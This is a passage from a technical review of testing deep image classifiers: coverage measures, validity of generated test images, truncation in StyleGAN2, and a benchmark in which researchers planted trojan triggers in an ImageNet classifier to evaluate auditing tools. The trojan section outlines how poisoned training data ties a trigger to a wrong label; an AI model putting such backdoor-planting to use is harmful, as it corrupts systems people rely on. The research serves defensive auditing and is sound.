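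According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), several studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of errors in natural test sets, but a positive one when the sets included adversarial images. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation. Coverage criteria divide the space of activations into many small cells. Adversarial images are spread throughout that space, while natural images are sparse in it. A search for adversarial images will therefore find errors and fill cells at the same time, without one causing the other.

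*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that searches driven by coverage are less effective than attacks that follow the gradient. But retraining networks on the gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven search had found. This favours coverage, because it had evidently led to faults of a different kind, which a count of errors would not show.

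### Measuring a whole layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, blame the poor results on treating neurons as separate units. They propose measuring how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread, because the neurons in a layer work together. Their measure, NLC, needs no threshold. It computes the variance of each neuron's output over the test images and the covariance of each pair of neurons, averages the absolute values within each layer, and sums the averages across layers.

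Kim and colleagues object that NLC lacks properties that any coverage measure needs. One is that adding a test should never lower coverage, because it cannot undo the earlier tests. If f measures coverage and a test set X is part of a set Y, then f(X) ≤ f(Y). Suppose two images give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

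Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any images that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the images. If the images with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score rises from 0 to 25 and then to 62.5. The reverse order gives 100 for the same four images. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to judge what fraction of the work is done.

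As an improvement, Kim and colleagues suggest the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread. They acknowledge that this would not solve the problems above. The determinant would also be zero for any layer with at least as many neurons as there are test images, because the outputs for 100 images, for example, can vary in at most 99 dimensions.

The two groups also disagree about what variety is. Yuan and colleagues assume that 10,000 different test photographs must score higher than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 of them. Kim and colleagues reply that noisy copies can produce very different responses in the network even if people see them as duplicates. Both can be correct, since the first group means variety in what the images show and the second means variety in the network's responses. A realistic generator mainly increases variety in what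 the images show.

### Images that count as tests

A test image is valid if people recognise it as belonging to the task's domain, and it preserves its label if it still shows its intended class. Suppose a search starts from a handwritten 4 and changes it until the network classifies it as a 9. If the result is a scribble, it is invalid. If it now looks like a 9 to people, it is valid, but the network is right. The search has found an error only if people still read the image as a 4.

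Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked whether images from three earlier test generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, were valid. They trained a variational autoencoder on the tested network's own training images and called a generated image invalid if the autoencoder gave it too low a probability. They set the cut-off where it best separated images of the right kind from unrelated ones, such as digits from clothing. On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid. In the worst cases, 73% to 100% were invalid, and every image from DeepConcolic failed the check.

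Invalid images also inflated the coverage scores. For one small digit classifier with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore covered 69.2% of the neurons and the first 100 invalid ones covered 67.3%. Together they covered 80.8%, which a developer who looked only at the score would have seen as an improvement.

However, the 42% figure depends on which model is used to check the tests. The autoencoder rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests for three digit classifiers and less than 1% for a fourth. A different generative model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of DLFuzz's digits. Both models measure how close an image is to the training images, not whether a person can read the digit, so they may also reject legible digits in unusual handwriting, which would make good tests.

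Dola and colleagues then added the autoencoder's probability to DeepXplore's objective. This produced more than five times as many valid tests for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers, and the valid tests covered at least as many neurons as before. Realism therefore does not have to reduce coverage, at least if one counts only valid tests. But the same autoencoder guided the search and classified the results as valid or invalid, so the gain might have been smaller with an independent check.

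*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, on five tasks. For each task and type of generator, the researchers drew 100 starting codes and kept those whose images the tested classifier classified correctly. A search then changed each code at random, kept the changes that brought the classifier closest to an error, and stopped at the first error or after 250 rounds. Two people judged each misclassified image, and 364 people took part in total.

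The table shows how many images the classifier got wrong at the larger of the two step sizes tested, how many of those both people found valid, and how many of the valid ones had kept their label.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
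| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

Across the five tasks, the diffusion model produced 429 misclassified images, of which 162 (38%) were valid and had kept their label. Counting all the errors would therefore have overstated the number of usable tests. The true share may be somewhat higher, because images on which the two judges disagreed do not count as valid.

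More errors can mean fewer usable tests. For house numbers, moving from the small to the large step raised the diffusion model's misclassified images from 66 to 95 but lowered the usable ones from 15 to 4. In other cases the large step often helped; on CIFAR-10, for example, it raised the diffusion model's usable tests from 29 to 37.

The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits, but the generators differed in training as well as architecture. Maryam and colleagues trained the other generators on the classifier's training images, whereas they only fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a far larger collection. Their ImageNet experiments also used only two of the dataset's 1,000 classes. The autoencoder's perfect success rate on teddy bears is based on only 14 usable starting images. The other 86 never became tests, so the success rate is a poor measure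 of coverage.

### Truncation: realism against variety

Many image generators have a control that trades variety for realism. In StyleGAN2, a type of GAN, it is called truncation. It pulls each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

With a strength of ψ = 1, the codes do not change. With ψ = 0.5, every code moves halfway to the average, so a value of 2.0 becomes 1.2 if its average is 0.4. Images generated from codes near the average tend to look better and more alike.

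Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured the effect on testing in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. They mixed part of a rival class's code into each starting code and looked for the smallest amount that changed the classifier's answer while keeping the image close to the starting one. Two people then checked 25 of these images for each setting. An image counts as "validated" if they judged it to be valid and still an example of its original class. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between the validated images.

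| Dataset | ψ | Starting codes | Validated, of 25 | Diversity | Reported fault rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 275 | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 118 | 16 | 0.338 | 13.5 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 504 | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 0.143 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 431 | 23 | 0.240 | 5.3 |
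| Fashion-MNIST | 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 0.166 | 6.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 526 | 25 | 0.170 | 4.8 |

On CIFAR-10, halving the distance to the average lowered diversity by a fifth, from 0.424 to 0.338, and raised the share of validated images from 52% to 64%. At first sight, it also almost tripled the fault rate, with the reported rate rising from 4.7% to 13.5%.

Merabishvili and colleagues define the fault rate as the share of validated images that the network misclassifies, but the published figures equal the number of validated faults divided by the number of starting codes (13/275 and 16/118). The published rate therefore measures how many validated faults the search found per starting code, not what share of the network's faults it found.

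The yield is the share of starting codes that led to a changed answer multiplied by the share of the resulting images that were validated. Without truncation, 25 of 275 starting codes (9.1%) led to a changed answer. With ψ = 0.5, 25 of 118 did (21.2%), an increase by a factor of 2.3. The share of validated images rose only by a factor of 1.2, a difference of three images out of 25, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain in yield therefore came from needing fewer starting codes.

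The mixing procedure may explain why fewer codes were needed. Truncation moves the codes of the source class and the rival class towards the same average, so the difference between them also shrinks by the factor ψ:

w′_source − w′_rival = ψ · (w_source − w_rival)

With ψ = 0.5, the rival is half as far away. The search accepts a changed answer only if the image has stayed close to the starting one, which is easier when the rival is close. The higher yield is therefore partly due to the acceptance rule and does not necessarily mean that the network is weaker near the average.

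A search can also have a high yield but find only a low share of the faults. Suppose one number in the code follows a standard normal distribution and a rare pose appears only when it exceeds 3. Without truncation, this happens in about one image in 740. Truncation with ψ = 0.5 and an average of zero halves the number, so the original would have to exceed 6, which happens about once in a billion images. The search will almost never find a fault that needs this pose, but will find faults near the average more often.

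The diversity score would barely reflect the loss, because it averages over pairs of images. For example, if images were points on a line from 0 to 1, a set with half its points at each end and none in the middle would score higher than a set spread evenly along the line. The average distance between two random points would be 0.50 in the first set and 0.33 in the second.

Truncation had less consistent effects on the other datasets. For MNIST, the validated share and the yield were highest at ψ = 0.6. For Fashion-MNIST, people accepted nearly all the images even without truncation, and the yield was lower at ψ = 0.5 than with no truncation. Lowering ψ separately for each code, and only as far as necessary, raised the yield to 9.3% on MNIST and 13.0% on Fashion-MNIST. This method also produced the most diverse images of any setting on MNIST, but it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Each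 setting had only 11 to 25 validated images, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Merabishvili and colleagues suggest that guidance in diffusion models could be tuned in the same way, but they tested only StyleGAN2 on images no more than 32 pixels wide.

### What realism excludes

Some faults are out of reach because the scenes that trigger them are too rare. Pei and colleagues recall a Tesla in autopilot mode that hit a trailer because the system had not recognised the trailer, which was white and high off the ground, against a bright sky. Like the elephant in the kitchen, the scene was natural but rare, and the test set did not include it. A generator trained on similar data might almost never produce it. If it appears in one sample in a million, even 100,000 random samples have less than a 10% chance of including it. A guided search can improve those odds, but only if the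 generator can produce the scene and the objective leads the search to it.

The safeguards that keep images valid also narrow the search. Maryam and colleagues kept every number in a latent code within the range they had observed for that generator. Their preliminary tests suggested that this was essential for validity, but it also excludes any image whose code falls outside that range. Another problem with GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of image in its training data. Its images can look excellent even when whole categories are missing.

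Other faults have unnatural triggers. Someone who can tamper with training data can teach a network to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a particular pattern. If the pattern is faint and fine-grained, an audit that uses a photographic prior will tend to miss it.

The last kind of exclusion concerns worst cases. Let m(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the network is wrong when m is negative. Let S be all the images an attacker could submit and R the realistic ones among them. Then

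min over R of m(x) ≥ min over S of m(x)

because every image in R is also in S. Suppose a realistic search lowers m from 2.0 to 0.5 and a search over all of S lowers it to −3.0. The first search finds no error, and its result is correct as far as it goes, but it gives no assurance against an attacker. Mouton and colleagues' ordinary medical classifiers, for example, failed almost completely under attack.

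By this argument, a weaker constraint can only make more faults reachable. But a search may miss a fault that it could reach, and people may not recognise a fault that it has found. Researchers can measure the whole process by planting faults, because they then know how many there are.

### Planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in an ImageNet classifier. They altered a small share of its training data so that a certain trigger would lead to a certain wrong answer. The triggers were of three types, four of each:

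- A patch, such as a smiley emoji or a green star, pasted into the image. These worked on 92% to 98% of new images.
- A style, such as jaguar fur or wood grain, applied to the whole image. These worked on 82% to 100%.
- An object that occurs naturally in photographs, such as a fork or a doughnut. These worked on 31% to 43%.

For example, the network learnt to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on images of a certain class; a green star, for instance, worked only on pictures of wallets. The tampering lowered the network's overall accuracy by just 2.9 percentage points.

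The researchers then used nine tools to synthesise probes for each wrong answer, without giving the tools any image that contained the trigger. For each tool, 100 people saw its ten best images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table compares the tools by how they constrain the image.

| Tool | Constraint | Rank by people's answers |
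|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Penalties on the size and strength of the change | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation in Fourier coordinates, of inner neurons or the class unit | Preference for coarse waves | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation with a pattern network, of inner neurons | Image computed by a small network | In between |
| Adversarial patch | Total variation and random transformations | In between |
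| Feature visualisation with a pattern network, of the class unit | Image computed by a small network | Among the best |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Trained image generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Patches cut from real images | Among the best |

A pattern network calculates the colour of each pixel from its position, which favours smooth, coherent shapes.

Even the best tools helped people find the trigger less than half the time, but the ranking shows that the range of images a tool can produce is not the main limit. Fourier coordinates can represent any image, including all 12 triggers, yet people learnt almost nothing from the results. The tools that used a generator or real patches could produce far fewer images and did much better. The pattern network also ranked among the best, although it had learnt from no photographs, so coherent shapes may matter more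 than photographic detail.

SNAFUE shows that a probe can have realistic parts without being realistic as a whole. It first synthesises a patch that fools the network, then looks for real image patches that produce similar activations, and pastes the most effective ones into other photographs. Each part of the resulting image is easy to name. The method can therefore test unusual combinations that a generator trained on whole photographs might rarely produce.

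No tool helped people find the style triggers. Several tools insert a patch into an existing image, so they cannot restyle the whole picture, but feature visualisation changes the whole picture and it failed too. The style triggers were some of the strongest, and elephant skin worked on every image, so a strong effect on the network did not make a fault easy to find.

Showing people the images from all nine tools at once gave the best results, although the lead was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools, since each has its own prior and it was hard to predict which would succeed on a given trigger. Replacing the human judges with CLIP gave worse results. In a separate test, 16 tools that highlight the important parts of a given image mostly struggled to beat a simple edge detector, even though the images already contained the trigger.

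The benchmark is easier than real debugging in two ways. First, training on altered data tends to tie a trigger very strongly to its answer. Second, people chose from a list of eight options, which they wouldn't have in a real audit, so a probe with roughly the right colours could lead them to the correct one. However, the benchmark has only 12 triggers, and a tool that missed them might still find other kinds of faults.
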